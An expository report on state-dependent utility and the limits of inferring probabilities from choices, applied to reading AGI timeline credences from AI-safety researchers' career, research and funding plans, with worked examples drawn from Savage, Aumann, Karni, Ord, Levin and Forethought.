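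An observer can explain a person's choices equally well with any other probabilities that rule out the same futures, by adjusting how much each future is assumed to matter to that person. According to *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), the economist Edi Karni has pressed this point on his colleagues for decades.

### What the urn measures

Savage's theorem derives a single set of probabilities from choices, but only by adopting a convention. Savage considered only utilities that give a prize the same number in every future, and the probabilities are unique among descriptions of that kind. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, point out that his postulates don't imply this convention. The postulates require a forecaster to rank prizes in the same order whichever future is real, but someone who would enjoy everything exactly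 half as much after AGI also meets that requirement.

Economists call a person's utility state-dependent when how much she values the same prize depends on which future occurs. State-dependent utility would distort the urn test, which put a forecaster's credence in AGI by 2035 at 0.45 because she was indifferent between winning a car if AGI arrives by then and winning it if she draws a red ball from an urn with 45 red balls out of 100.

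Let her real credence be *p*, and let the car be worth *v* to her after AGI and 1 without it. The AGI bet is then worth *pv*. The urn bet is worth 0.45 × (*pv* + 1 − *p*), because a red ball can win her the car in either future. Several credences make the two equal:

| Value of the car after AGI, compared with no AGI | Her credence in AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 0.29 |
| The same | 0.45 |
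| Half as much | 0.62 |
| A tenth as much | 0.89 |

If the car would be worthless to her after AGI, she would never prefer the AGI bet, however sure she was that AGI was coming, so the observer would record her credence as zero.

### Aumann's letter to Savage

Robert Aumann, who had helped devise the urn method, raised this problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. The economist Jacques Drèze published the letter in a 1987 book.

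The letter, as Karni and colleagues retell it, describes a man who loves his wife very much. She falls ill and will die without a routine but dangerous operation. Someone offers the man a choice between betting $100 on her survival and betting it on a coin toss. He may think her chances are even and still prefer to bet on her survival, because $100 would be "somehow worthless" to him if she died, and the coin bet could pay out even then.

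Suppose the $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0 if she dies, and his credence in her survival is *p*. The bet on survival is worth *p* and the bet on the coin is worth *p*/2. He therefore prefers to bet on her survival even if he gives her a 1% chance, while an observer who follows Savage's method concludes that he gives her more than 50%. Aumann thought nothing in the example counted as a consequence in Savage's sense, a result with the same value in every state of the world.

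Baccelli reports that Savage answered by describing the prizes more fully. On this view, the man is choosing among results such as "$100 and my wife has survived" and "$100 and my wife has died", rather than among sums of money. These are different prizes, so he can value them differently without breaking any postulate.

One drawback of this answer is that it adds to the impossible acts that people must rank for Savage's theorem to apply. The man would now have to consider an act that yields "$100 and my wife has survived" even if she dies.

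Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, prove that, for gambles with finitely many results, a version of the theorem can do without most of these acts. It needs only two results that a person could get in every state and that aren't equally good, but each must still be worth the same in every future. Someone inferring a timeline from choices would have to find two results whose difference in value AGI wouldn't change, and income, a career, a pension and perhaps even health could all fail that test. The abstract of *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) makes a similar objection, that assuming the same possible consequences in every state makes no sense when one of the risks is death.

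Baccelli adds that Savage's answer rules out state-dependent utility by definition, even in cases that nobody finds puzzling. For example, insurance economists routinely assume that illness raises or lowers the value of money to a person.

### Four widowers

In Baccelli's version, the man is a surgeon, and his wife wants his professional opinion before she agrees to the operation. She has a decision theorist infer it from his bets. How far the inferred opinion is from his actual one depends on how he would react to her death.

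In the first case he would become cautious with money. His utility for *x* dollars is *x* if she lives and the square root of *x* if she dies, and he thinks both outcomes are equally likely. He can bet either on her death or on an event that has a 10% chance of happening and can happen only if she lives. If the prize is $100, the bet on the event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he chooses the event and seems to think it is likelier than her death. If the prize is $9, the bet on the event is worth 0.9 and the bet on her death is worth 1.5, so he chooses her death and seems to think it is likelier than the event.

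In the second case, he would give up worldly things and dislike having any money. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on her death. In both these cases his bets break one of Savage's postulates, so the decision theorist can at least tell that something is wrong.

In the other two cases, his bets satisfy every postulate, so the theorist gets no such warning. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he doesn't care how a bet pays out in that event, and the theorist infers that he considers her death impossible. If he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, the theorist infers that he gives her a 2/3 chance of survival, when he really thinks it is 1/2.

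Baccelli concludes that, without a further assumption about utility, we can infer only one thing about a person's beliefs from her preferences. If she cares what happens to her bets in some future, she gives that future a probability above zero. This is very weak evidence about timelines. Whether a researcher gives up an afternoon or her whole career to prepare for AGI by 2030, her choice shows only that she doesn't think it is impossible. Nor does making no preparations show that a person thinks AGI is impossible, since she may think it is certain and that nothing she does will matter.

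### Dollars or yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that this problem arises even with small sums of money, so an observer cannot avoid it by choosing prizes carefully and keeping away from cases of grief and catastrophe.

In one example, a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen. A woman is indifferent among three tickets, one for each rate, that pay $1 if that rate occurs and nothing otherwise. If a dollar is worth the same to her at every rate, she must think the three rates are equally likely.

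But the ticket that pays $1 at the first rate could just as well pay 100 yen, and the other two could pay 125 and 150 yen. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, her indifference means that 100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃, so her probabilities are about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. She makes the same choices, and her preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, whether the observer counts in dollars or yen.

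Computing time could take the place of yen. Suppose a dollar will buy one hour of computing at the end of 2035 if AGI hasn't arrived and four hours if it has, and a researcher is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning one in the second. If she values dollars equally in both futures, her credence in AGI by 2035 is 0.5. If she values hours of computing equally, it is 0.2. Nothing in her choices makes one of these the natural unit. (Financial markets raise the same issue on a larger scale, since the probabilities that traders read from prices already include what money is worth in each future.)

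### Ways to separate the two

An observer could settle for the products instead of looking for probabilities. Some decision theorists recommend this because the products are enough to predict many of a person's choices, as they were for the foundation's third project. Baccelli rejects it, arguing that beliefs are sometimes what one wants to know. The products are enough for someone who only has to work alongside Director A, but they would mislead someone who wants to adopt her opinion about when AGI will arrive, because they would suggest a probability of 67% when hers is 20%.

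Drèze's own solution, first published in 1961, uses people's power to influence events. Economists call this moral hazard, and it usually undermines attempts to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Baccelli gives the example of an archer who will win $100 if he misses a target and can miss on purpose.

Actions that change the probabilities help because they also change K, the number that divided every expected utility in the rescaling. When K is the same for every action, dividing by it doesn't change which action has the highest expected utility. When K differs between actions, it can. Suppose the head of an AI laboratory can leave the chance of AGI by 2035 at 0.3, with an expected utility of 10, or raise it to 0.6, with an expected utility of 11. She raises it. If an observer rescales with k = 2 for early AGI and k = 1 for late AGI, K is 1.3 for the first action and 1.6 for the second,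 so the expected utilities become 7.7 and 6.9. Under the rescaled description she would have left the chance at 0.3, so the observer can discard that description.

*State-dependent utility and decision theory* (Drèze and Rustichini, 2000) surveys what this method can identify. When a person has no influence over events, her choices don't identify her probabilities. When she can shift those probabilities in every direction, her choices identify the whole set of probabilities she can bring about. When her influence is between these extremes, the identification is only partial.

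Most people who plan around AGI have no noticeable influence over its date, so the method can't be used on them. It might work on the head of a leading laboratory, but her credence about the date would then depend partly on what she intends to do. The observer would also have to know that she has this influence. Baccelli (2019) argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that the bets of a person who can influence events may still fit Savage's framework, so her bets alone needn't reveal her influence.

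### Questions about impossible choices

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, took a different approach that doesn't require the person to have any influence over events. The observer collects her preferences among hypothetical lotteries as well as her ordinary choices. Each lottery has stated odds, and each result specifies the future as well as what she has in it, such as "AGI has arrived and you have a car". Because the odds are stated, her answers depend only on how much she values each result, not on her own beliefs about AGI.

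The forecaster who switched at 45 red balls faces four possible results, since AGI may or may not arrive and she may or may not get the car. Suppose she likes "no AGI and no car" least and "AGI and a car" most, and score these 0 and 1. She says that "no AGI and a car" is exactly as good as a 2% chance of the best result and a 98% chance of the worst, so it scores 0.02. "AGI and no car" scores 0.99 by the same method. The car therefore adds 0.02 to her utility without AGI and 0.01 with it. Because the car is worth half as much to her if AGI arrives, her switch at 45 red balls implies a credence in AGI of 0.62.

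The method assumes that the values she reports are the ones behind her actual choices, and it requires those values to be very precise. If she had scored "AGI and no car" at 0.98, the car would have added 0.02 in both futures and her inferred credence would have been 0.45. Larger prizes would make the result less sensitive to small errors in her answers, but the arrival of AGI may matter so much more than any prize that some of this difficulty always remains.

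In 1983 Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind published a version of Karni and Schmeidler's original paper that used hypothetical lotteries with only one fixed set of odds for the futures. According to Karni and colleagues, the probabilities this version produced depended on which odds the theorist happened to pick. The original paper had avoided this problem by allowing all possible odds, but economists realised this only later. The original appeared in a journal in 2016.

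Baccelli considers this the simplest solution but acknowledges a drawback. The forecaster has to compare having a particular car in a world where AGI has arrived with having a particular car in a world where it hasn't, and nobody can ever offer her that choice. He argues that any complete solution must use preferences of this kind if the person has no influence over the events. The solution can even help with the man to whom nothing would matter if his wife died. It shows that he is indifferent to bets on her death because he wouldn't care about the money, not because he thinks she can't die, although it still can't determine how probable he thinks her death is.

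An observer willing to ask a forecaster strange questions about hypothetical lotteries could simply ask for her credence instead. Baccelli replies that part of the evidence still comes from real choices, so the resulting beliefs are ones she is prepared to act on. But a forecaster like Yudkowsky, who distrusts any number he might say aloud, would probably distrust his answers about the lotteries just as much.

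Karni has also worked on models in which the observer sees how a person would respond to new information. News about AGI isn't enough by itself to separate credence from value. Two forecasters might both switch at 45 red balls, one with a credence of 0.45 who values the car equally in both futures, and one with a credence of 0.62 who values it half as much after AGI. Suppose a laboratory then announces a result that both think is twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. Their credences rise to 0.62 and 0.77, but both now switch at 62 balls, because the rescaled beliefs change with evidence exactly as the real ones do.

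The observer can do better by having them bet on the news itself. Suppose both think the result has an 80% chance of appearing next month if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 40% chance otherwise. The first forecaster then gives the result a probability of 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the second gives it 0.65. If the prize is a dinner next month, they will enjoy it equally whatever happens in 2035, so the observer can infer these two figures from their bets and work backwards to their probabilities of AGI by 2035, 0.45 and 0.62. This method requires a prize that they will have used up before AGI can affect its value. The observer must also know how strongly each forecaster connects the news with AGI, which may be as hard to discover as their timelines.

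### When the probabilities depend on the values

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in the 1960s, using mathematics by Ethan Bolker, that treats futures, actions and prizes all as propositions, such as "I take the job" and "AGI arrives by 2035". A person gives each proposition a probability P and a value V, which measures how much they would welcome the news that it is true.

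Savage's convention isn't available because there are no separate prizes to hold constant. The numbers k(s) must now depend on how good each future is, so they can't be chosen freely.

Let P be a proposition's probability, V its value, and Q the product of the two. If two propositions can't both be true, the P of "one or the other" is the sum of their Ps, and its Q is the sum of their Qs. One can therefore draw each proposition as an arrow that goes P units across and Q units up, and combine two incompatible propositions by placing their arrows end to end. The slope of an arrow, Q/P, is the proposition's value V, so the person prefers the proposition whose arrow has the greater slope.

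Turning or stretching the whole diagram can change both numbers for every arrow without changing which of two arrows is steeper. For example, if the scale of value is set so that the world as the person now expects it scores 0, we can choose a number *c*, replace P with P + *c*Q and leave Q alone. The new probabilities still add up correctly, because P and Q both do. The new value of a proposition is V/(1 + *c*V), which rises whenever V rises, as long as 1 + *c*V is positive for every possible outcome.

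Suppose a researcher is choosing between an urgent project and a long one, and currently gives all four combinations of project and AGI date the same probability. The last two columns use *c* = −0.1.

| Proposition | P | V | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI, urgent project | 0.25 | −1 | 0.275 | −0.91 |
| Early AGI, long project | 0.25 | −4 | 0.350 | −2.86 |
| Late AGI, urgent project | 0.25 | 2 | 0.200 | 2.50 |
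| Late AGI, long project | 0.25 | 3 | 0.175 | 4.29 |
| Urgent project | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.53 |
| Long project | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.525 | −0.48 |

Both descriptions rank every proposition in the same order and recommend the urgent project, but her credence in early AGI is 0.5 in the first and 0.625 in the second. Other choices of *c* would give any figure between about 0.19 and 0.92. An observer couldn't narrow this range even by knowing both what she would do and which news would please her more, including news about AGI itself.

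The second description oddly treats her choice of project as evidence about when AGI will arrive. It gives early AGI a 58% chance if she takes the urgent project and a 67% chance if she takes the long one, whereas in the original description the date was independent of her choice. An interpreter who is sure that she sees no connection between her choice and the date can reject the second description, but Jeffrey's axioms alone don't exclude it.

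The possible values also limit how far the diagram can turn. If value has no upper or lower limit, 1 + *c*V will be negative for some outcomes unless *c* is 0, so the probabilities are unique. It would be odd if what an observer could know about someone's timeline depended on whether that person thought there was a limit to how good or bad the future could be.

### Probability as caring

Perhaps choices can't separate how likely a future is from how much a person cares about it because the two are the same thing. Wei Dai raised this possibility in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. If all possible worlds exist, a probability could be a measure of how much one cares about each world, since it can't be a guess about which one is real.

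A researcher who cares four times as much about worlds with early AGI as about the rest would rather have one extra unit of preparation in those worlds than three in the others. She may still dread early AGI, because caring about a world in this sense doesn't mean hoping for it.

The proposal is attractive partly because probabilities are puzzling. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, an essay that builds on Dai's work among others, starts from the observation that a 10% chance of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world. The proposal can also account for learning. After a laboratory announces a result, nothing the researcher does can affect the worlds where it announced something else, so she can ignore them and divide her concern among the rest in the same proportions as before, as conditionalising would require.

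Dai's proposal leaves no room for forecasting, however. If one person gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8, we ordinarily think they disagree and that evidence could show one of them to be badly wrong. On Dai's proposal, they only care about different things. Cotra's 2020 report would not have been mistaken about when the computing power would be affordable, but would only have reflected an unusual concern with worlds where algorithms improve slowly. Yet other people checked her figure of 30% a year against measurements and found it much too low.

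A defender of Dai's proposal could reply that some ways of caring are more sensible than others, and that a sensible person cares most about simple worlds in which past patterns continue. But to work out how much to care about AGI in 2035, that person would have to study computing trends and benchmark results just as a forecaster does, so the dispute would be mostly about what to call the answer. Dai's proposal is nearly right as a description of what an observer can infer from choices alone, but much less convincing as a description of what a forecaster is trying to get right.

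### What weighing some paths shows

When Yudkowsky talks about "weighing some paths through time more than others", each weight is the product of how likely a path is and how much is at stake on it. If his plans meet the conditions of the theorems, we can infer these weights from the plans and use them to predict what he will do next. To get a median date from the weights, he also needs a premise about how much is at stake on each path.

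Suppose a person gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2050 but thinks an hour of work does four times as much good if it does. Futures in which AGI arrives before 2050 get a weight of 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the rest get 0.75. Most of the planning weight falls before 2050, so an onlooker would infer an earlier median than the person holds. The error can also run the other way. Someone who expects AGI soon but thinks it is too late to influence an early arrival will plan for later dates than they expect.

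Yudkowsky concedes that his outward behaviour seems to reveal a median AGI date well before 2050. He can ask himself whether he works as he does because he expects AGI early or because work is most needed if AGI comes early. His readers see only the work, so they would have to learn from his statements, or from what they know about such work, how much an extra hour would help if AGI came early and if it came late.

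A rough range for the relative values can be enough to narrow the estimate. If an observer knows only that the foundation values an early unit between one and four times as highly as a late one, they can conclude from its two-to-one planning weights that its credence in early AGI is between 1/3 and 2/3. An observer who knows nothing about those values can conclude only that the foundation thinks both early and late AGI are possible.

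## What a career or research plan reveals about expected dates

People who work on AI risk rarely say in full how much good they expect their work to do in each possible future, but they argue in public about which futures it would matter most in. An observer can use those arguments to help infer their credences from their planning weights. A choice between two options only sets a limit on someone's credences, as the student's enrolment did, while how someone divides their effort can give a figure.

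### Five years of training

A researcher can spend five years in training, producing nothing useful, and then produce three times as much per year as she could now. Her output counts only until AGI arrives. She thinks the hazard rate for AGI is constant, so her expected wait is always *m* years.

If she starts work now, she can expect to produce *m* units, one for each year before AGI. If she trains, AGI first has to hold off for five years, which has a probability of e^(−5/*m*). If it does, she can expect another *m* years of work at triple the output. Training is therefore better if

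3 × *m* × e^(−5/*m*) > *m*, so *m* > 5/ln 3 ≈ 4.55

With a constant hazard rate, the median wait is the mean wait multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.693). Training is worthwhile if her median wait is more than about 3.2 years. If training multiplies her output by only 1.5, the mean wait has to exceed 5/ln 1.5, or about 12.3 years, and the median has to exceed about 8.5 years.

The first threshold is a median of 3.2 years, which is lower than most people would guess, since they would probably assume that anyone who starts a five-year course thinks AGI is more than five years away. At that median she has only a one-in-three chance of finishing the course, but the tripled output exactly makes up for that.

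Her enrolment is consistent with a median of four years or forty. If she also turned down a different five-year course that would have multiplied her output by 1.5, the observer could put her median between 3.2 and 8.5 years, but few people receive two offers that narrow the range this much.

These thresholds depend on the hazard rate being constant. For someone certain of the exact date, spending five years to triple her output is worthwhile only if that date is more than 7.5 years away. If the five years would multiply her output by only 1.5, the date must be more than 15 years away. The wide and narrow forecasters from the start of the report both had a median of 2036, which is ten years away and beyond the 8.5-year threshold. Suppose that each would work until 2066 if AGI never came, and that their probabilities change steadily between the dates in their table.

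| | Expected years of work before AGI, 2027–2031 | Expected years of work before AGI, 2032–2066 | Output if they start now | Output if they train (× 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 4.0 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| Narrow | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 11.7 |

Here only the wide forecaster should train, because the training keeps producing value until AGI arrives and the wide forecaster sees a good chance of a very long wait. In the earlier example, where a finished doctorate had a fixed value, only the narrow forecaster chose to train. So an observer has to know what the student thinks the degree is for before inferring anything about dates from enrolment.

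The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it. He gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. That risk reduces a book's expected value by only about a fifth. If a writer's next best project would do half as much good but have its effect immediately, the book is the better choice unless she thinks AI is more likely than not to arrive first. An observer who sees her sign the book contract can therefore infer only that she puts that chance below 50%.

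### A 60/40 split

A plan that divides effort between futures says more, because the planner could have put the dividing line anywhere. Let *x* be the share of a research group's effort that goes to early AGI, *p* its credence in early AGI, and Lₑ and Lₗ its leverage in early and late futures, meaning how much good a given amount of extra effort does if that future turns out to be the real one. Assume that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort on a future adds the same amount of good there. The group then wants to maximise

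*p*Lₑ ln *x* + (1 − *p*)Lₗ ln(1 − *x*)

At the best split, moving an hour from one side to the other gains nothing, so *p*Lₑ/*x* = (1 − *p*)Lₗ/(1 − *x*). Rearranging gives

*x*/(1 − *x*) = *p*Lₑ/((1 − *p*)Lₗ)

Effort is proportional to probability times leverage. If the group spends 60% of its effort on early AGI, an observer can infer the probability it assigns to early AGI only by assuming a value for the leverage. The last column shows that probability if the good done grows with the square root of effort instead, so that returns diminish more slowly.

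| Effort in early futures counts | Credence in early AGI, logarithmic returns | Credence in early AGI, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| As much as in late ones | 60% | 55% |
| Four times as much | 27% | 23% |
| A quarter as much | 86% | 83% |

Misjudging how fast returns diminish throws the observer's estimate off by a few percentage points here, while misjudging leverage can make a group that doubts early AGI look nearly sure of it.

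With linear returns, where the thousandth hour does as much good as the first, the group should put everything into whichever future has the larger product of probability and leverage. A plan devoted wholly to early AGI then implies a credence in early AGI above 50% if leverage is equal, above 20% if effort aimed at early AGI does four times as much good, and above 80% if it does a quarter as much. Returns to one person's work are often closer to linear than to logarithmic, since one more person hardly changes the returns in a large field. This is a reason to trust a whole organisation's budget more than any one member's job as evidence of expected dates.

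### A master's degree before AGI

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin (2026) works through a real decision of this kind. A person who wants to do as much good as possible is considering a master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, and would make no difference after that. Levin answers the question in four ways.

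The first calculation uses only the median arrival date. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, starting work now gives seven years of work, while doing the degree first gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, also equivalent to seven. The second calculation uses a distribution of arrival dates, as Ord recommends, and the degree comes out barely ahead.

The third uses the timing of the decisions that will matter most for how AI turns out, instead of the arrival of AI. Some of those decisions will come before the milestone and some after. Levin uses rough figures that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, which put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Up to 2036, someone without the degree covers 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance, and someone with it covers (25 + 20) × 1.4 = 63.

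The fourth adjusts for leverage. Levin multiplies the years before 2029 by three and the years after 2036 by a third, which changes the shares to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Starting work now is then worth 87 points and the degree about 60. The degree is the worse choice whenever a unit of work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as a later one. Levin says the multipliers may be totally wrong, since they come from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey.

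Levin has taken a four-year leave from a master's degree and will probably not go back. The forecast Levin borrows from Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, but a reader could easily infer a much earlier median from the leave alone. Mistaking the planning weights for a forecast would also lead to the wrong median. The leverage-adjusted weights would put it around the start of 2030, about a year too early, and the unadjusted importance figures would put it in late 2034, more than three years too late.

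### Whether early futures offer more leverage

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, noticed that his timelines were getting shorter and wondered whether his plans should favour short timelines even more than that shift alone warranted. If AGI comes soon, AI safety will have had less attention, so each person's work may count for more.

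The argument from neglectedness is that, with logarithmic returns, an extra researcher adds four times as much to a field of 1,000 people as to one of 4,000. A field that grows by 19% a year quadruples in eight years, so neglectedness alone could produce the fourfold leverage in the table above. With that leverage, a 60/40 split implies a credence of 27%, so a reader who takes such a plan as a forecast will infer a date that is too early.

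Greenblatt's other main argument, as Levin summarises it, is that early futures are easier to plan for. If AGI arrives in two years, we can probably name the companies that will build it, the techniques they will use and the politicians who will be in office. In a reply to Ord, Greenblatt accepted that timelines are very uncertain but thought most people should still focus on short ones. He added that early futures are riskier, and that preparing for them tends to be more useful if AGI is late than preparing for late futures is if AGI is early. These arguments bias a reader who infers dates from plans towards early dates. Greenblatt also expects AGI sooner than Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, so their advice differs because of their forecasts as well as their views on leverage.

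Ord had earlier drawn nearly the opposite advice from the point about aiming. In 2014 a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that we are "nearsighted with respect to time", and that research on such a distant threat could easily address the wrong risk or duplicate what other people would do anyway. He thought specific research done then might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, but that choosing a direction, gaining skills and recruiting people might be worth ten times as much if done early.

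A reader of plans from 2014 would therefore often have been right to take technical research as a sign of short timelines and recruitment as a sign of long ones, but Ord lists exceptions. Some early research shows whether a risk is real, makes a subject respectable enough to attract academics, or helps with fundraising. A researcher who expected AGI in 2050 might write a technical paper for any of these reasons, and the reader would infer too early a date. The reader would infer too late a date for someone who expected AGI soon but raised money because she didn't yet know which problem to spend it on.

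Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, is the most careful challenge to the case for prioritising early futures. They compare futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They mainly argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is a good one. The value of the work is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover, and both may depend on when that automation happens.

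To estimate the second factor, each of them multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes almost all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that people with good enough values have some power, and that they don't go wrong when they reflect and bargain. Taylor's figures were

2027: 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21

2035: 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27

MacAskill's results were much lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, but only the ratio matters for comparing dates. The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case on Taylor's numbers, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point if automation came in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if automation came in 2027. Both thought 2045 worse than 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably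 control more of the future by then.

Forethought advises different people to plan for different AGI dates. Researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start at once probably do most to prevent a takeover if AGI comes early, because skilled people will be scarce. Funders do more if it comes around 2035, since nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should lean towards 2045, because a good future is then more likely to survive long enough to benefit from their work. So a researcher, a funder and someone working against coups could share one timeline distribution and still plan for dates almost twenty years apart. A reader who treated their plans as forecasts would probably infer a date that is too early from the researcher's plan and one that is too late from the plan of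 the person working against coups.

MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have favoured the 2027 case if they had used a slightly different model or made their estimates on another day. An observer can use their reasoning about leverage but shouldn't rely on their numbers.

Delaney (2026), in *What timelines to act on*, weighs much the same considerations and tentatively favours acting on 30th-percentile timelines, meaning the date by which a planner thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. That date is the end of 2030 for the wide forecaster, six years before the median, and the middle of 2034 for the narrow one, two and a half years before the median. An observer who knew that a planner followed this rule could correct for it, but the size of the correction depends on the shape of the planner's distribution, which the observer is trying to infer.

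### Work that can wait and work that can't

Another reason to favour early dates is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. Delaney points out that it is easier to move from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse, because if AGI turns out to be far off, there will be time to make a new plan.

It can distort a plan even when leverage is the same in both futures. Imagine that AGI will arrive in either ten years or twenty, and that a research group has the same staff throughout. In the first decade it divides its effort, with a share *x* going to the early date. If AGI hasn't arrived after ten years, everyone works on the late date for the second decade, so the late date receives 2 − *x* decades of effort in total. With logarithmic returns the group maximises

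*p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(2 − *x*)

The best share of effort to spend on the early date is *x* = 2*p*, where *p* is the group's credence in that date, as long as *p* is no more than one half. A group that now splits its effort 60/40 between the early and late dates would have a credence of 30% in the early date, half of what the simple formula gave. If its credence were 50%, it should do nothing for the late date until the first decade is over. An observer during that decade would see no sign that the group thinks AGI is as likely to take twenty years as ten.

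Some of the work for the late date can't wait, although the calculation assumes it can. Ord compares certain kinds of research to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to be finished before the next can start and extra workers don't help much. Movement building also needs an early start, because recruits bring in more recruits. He estimates that an hour of it early on could produce a hundred hours of work later. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may need a decade to reach influential ones.

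A plan that takes years to produce results tends to make readers overestimate how late the planner expects AGI. A woman who starts a youth programme this year may think there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive before any of its students graduate. She may have started it now because starting in 2035 would be useless. The programme's length shows that she wants to help if AGI arrives after they graduate, but she may think that is the less likely outcome.

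Lead times can also make a forecast look earlier than it is. If a safety technique takes three years to test and adopt, a laboratory that expects AGI in 2036 must develop the technique by 2033. A reader who saw only the research deadline and took it for the expected date of AGI would be three years too early.

A research project can be worth starting even if the researcher expects AGI to arrive long before it is finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems may take up unfinished lines of research when they become capable enough. A half-developed research agenda would then give people something specific to ask those systems to work on, so they would rely less on the systems' own judgement. On this view, someone could begin a twenty-year programme in mathematics while expecting AGI in three years. The argument is more plausible now that AI systems settle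 old problems in mathematics, and it makes a long research plan weaker evidence of long timelines. Such a plan was fairly good evidence before AI could do research, because hardly anyone would have started twenty years of work that they expected to abandon after three.

Some plans carry no information about expected dates. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI models. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argues that most changes in timelines don't affect what people should do if they have a strong intervention. If a campaign is the best option whether AGI is two years away or twenty, people with either timeline have the same reason to join, and an observer can't infer a person's timeline from the fact that they joined.

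### Dividing the work within a team

In a hypothetical team of ten, everyone thinks early AGI has a 60% probability and that leverage is equal whether AGI comes early or late. If returns are logarithmic, six of them should prepare for early AGI and four for late AGI. An observer who read each person's career as a forecast would wrongly conclude that the two groups disagree about when AGI will arrive.

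Inferring one person's timeline from her choice of work can err in either direction, depending on what others are doing. Suppose seven people already work on early AGI and two on late AGI. If *p* is her probability of early AGI, she would add about *p*/7 by joining the early side and (1 − *p*)/2 by joining the late side, so she should join the late side unless *p* is above 7/9, or 78%. She could therefore work on late AGI while thinking early AGI more than three times as likely. If the numbers were reversed, she could choose early work while giving early AGI a probability of only 25%.

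People's plans also depend on what they can do. According to Delaney, people in frontier AI companies and important government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same credences. Employees can act now, while students won't have much influence for years. Company employees' plans will therefore suggest earlier dates than students' plans. Some of that difference may reflect different beliefs, if employees see evidence that students don't, but their plans would differ even if their beliefs were the same.

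An observer can avoid part of this problem by looking at a whole team's budget instead of individual careers, provided somebody coordinates the team. In a loose field of researchers and funders, each person responds to what they believe the others are doing, so the combined allocation may not match anyone's distribution over dates.

### Playing to one's outs

In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, a player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win the game and play as though one of them will turn up, because a player who only tries to limit the damage usually loses anyway. Players call this playing to your outs. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish recommended it to people who think AI will probably kill everyone. He was responding to Yudkowsky's claim that humanity was very likely doomed and should aim to die with dignity, by which Yudkowsky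 meant improving the odds of survival however low they were. Ladish agreed with that strategy but thought the slogan was demoralising.

A pessimist who thinks survival is possible only if AGI comes late will plan for late AGI, however unlikely she thinks it is. Delaney notes that an optimist, who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, may also think that most of the danger lies in futures where AGI comes unusually early, and so will concentrate on those.

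Forecasters often model this with a logistic success curve, on which a given effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whatever the starting odds. The effort changes the probability most when success is about as likely as failure, and hardly at all near 0% or 100%. For small efforts, the change is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the chance of survival without the extra effort. In the table below, both planners give early AGI a probability of 70%. The last column shows the early future's share of the total after multiplying each future's probability by *s*(1 − *s*).

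| | Chance of survival if AGI is early | Chance of survival if AGI is late | Planning weight on early AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2% | 40% | 16% |
| Optimist | 80% | 99% | 97% |

Anyone who read these plans as forecasts would conclude that the pessimist expects AGI late and the optimist is almost certain it will come early. To correct this mistake, an observer needs to know how dangerous each planner thinks AGI would be at each date, and people disagree about that at least as much as about timelines.

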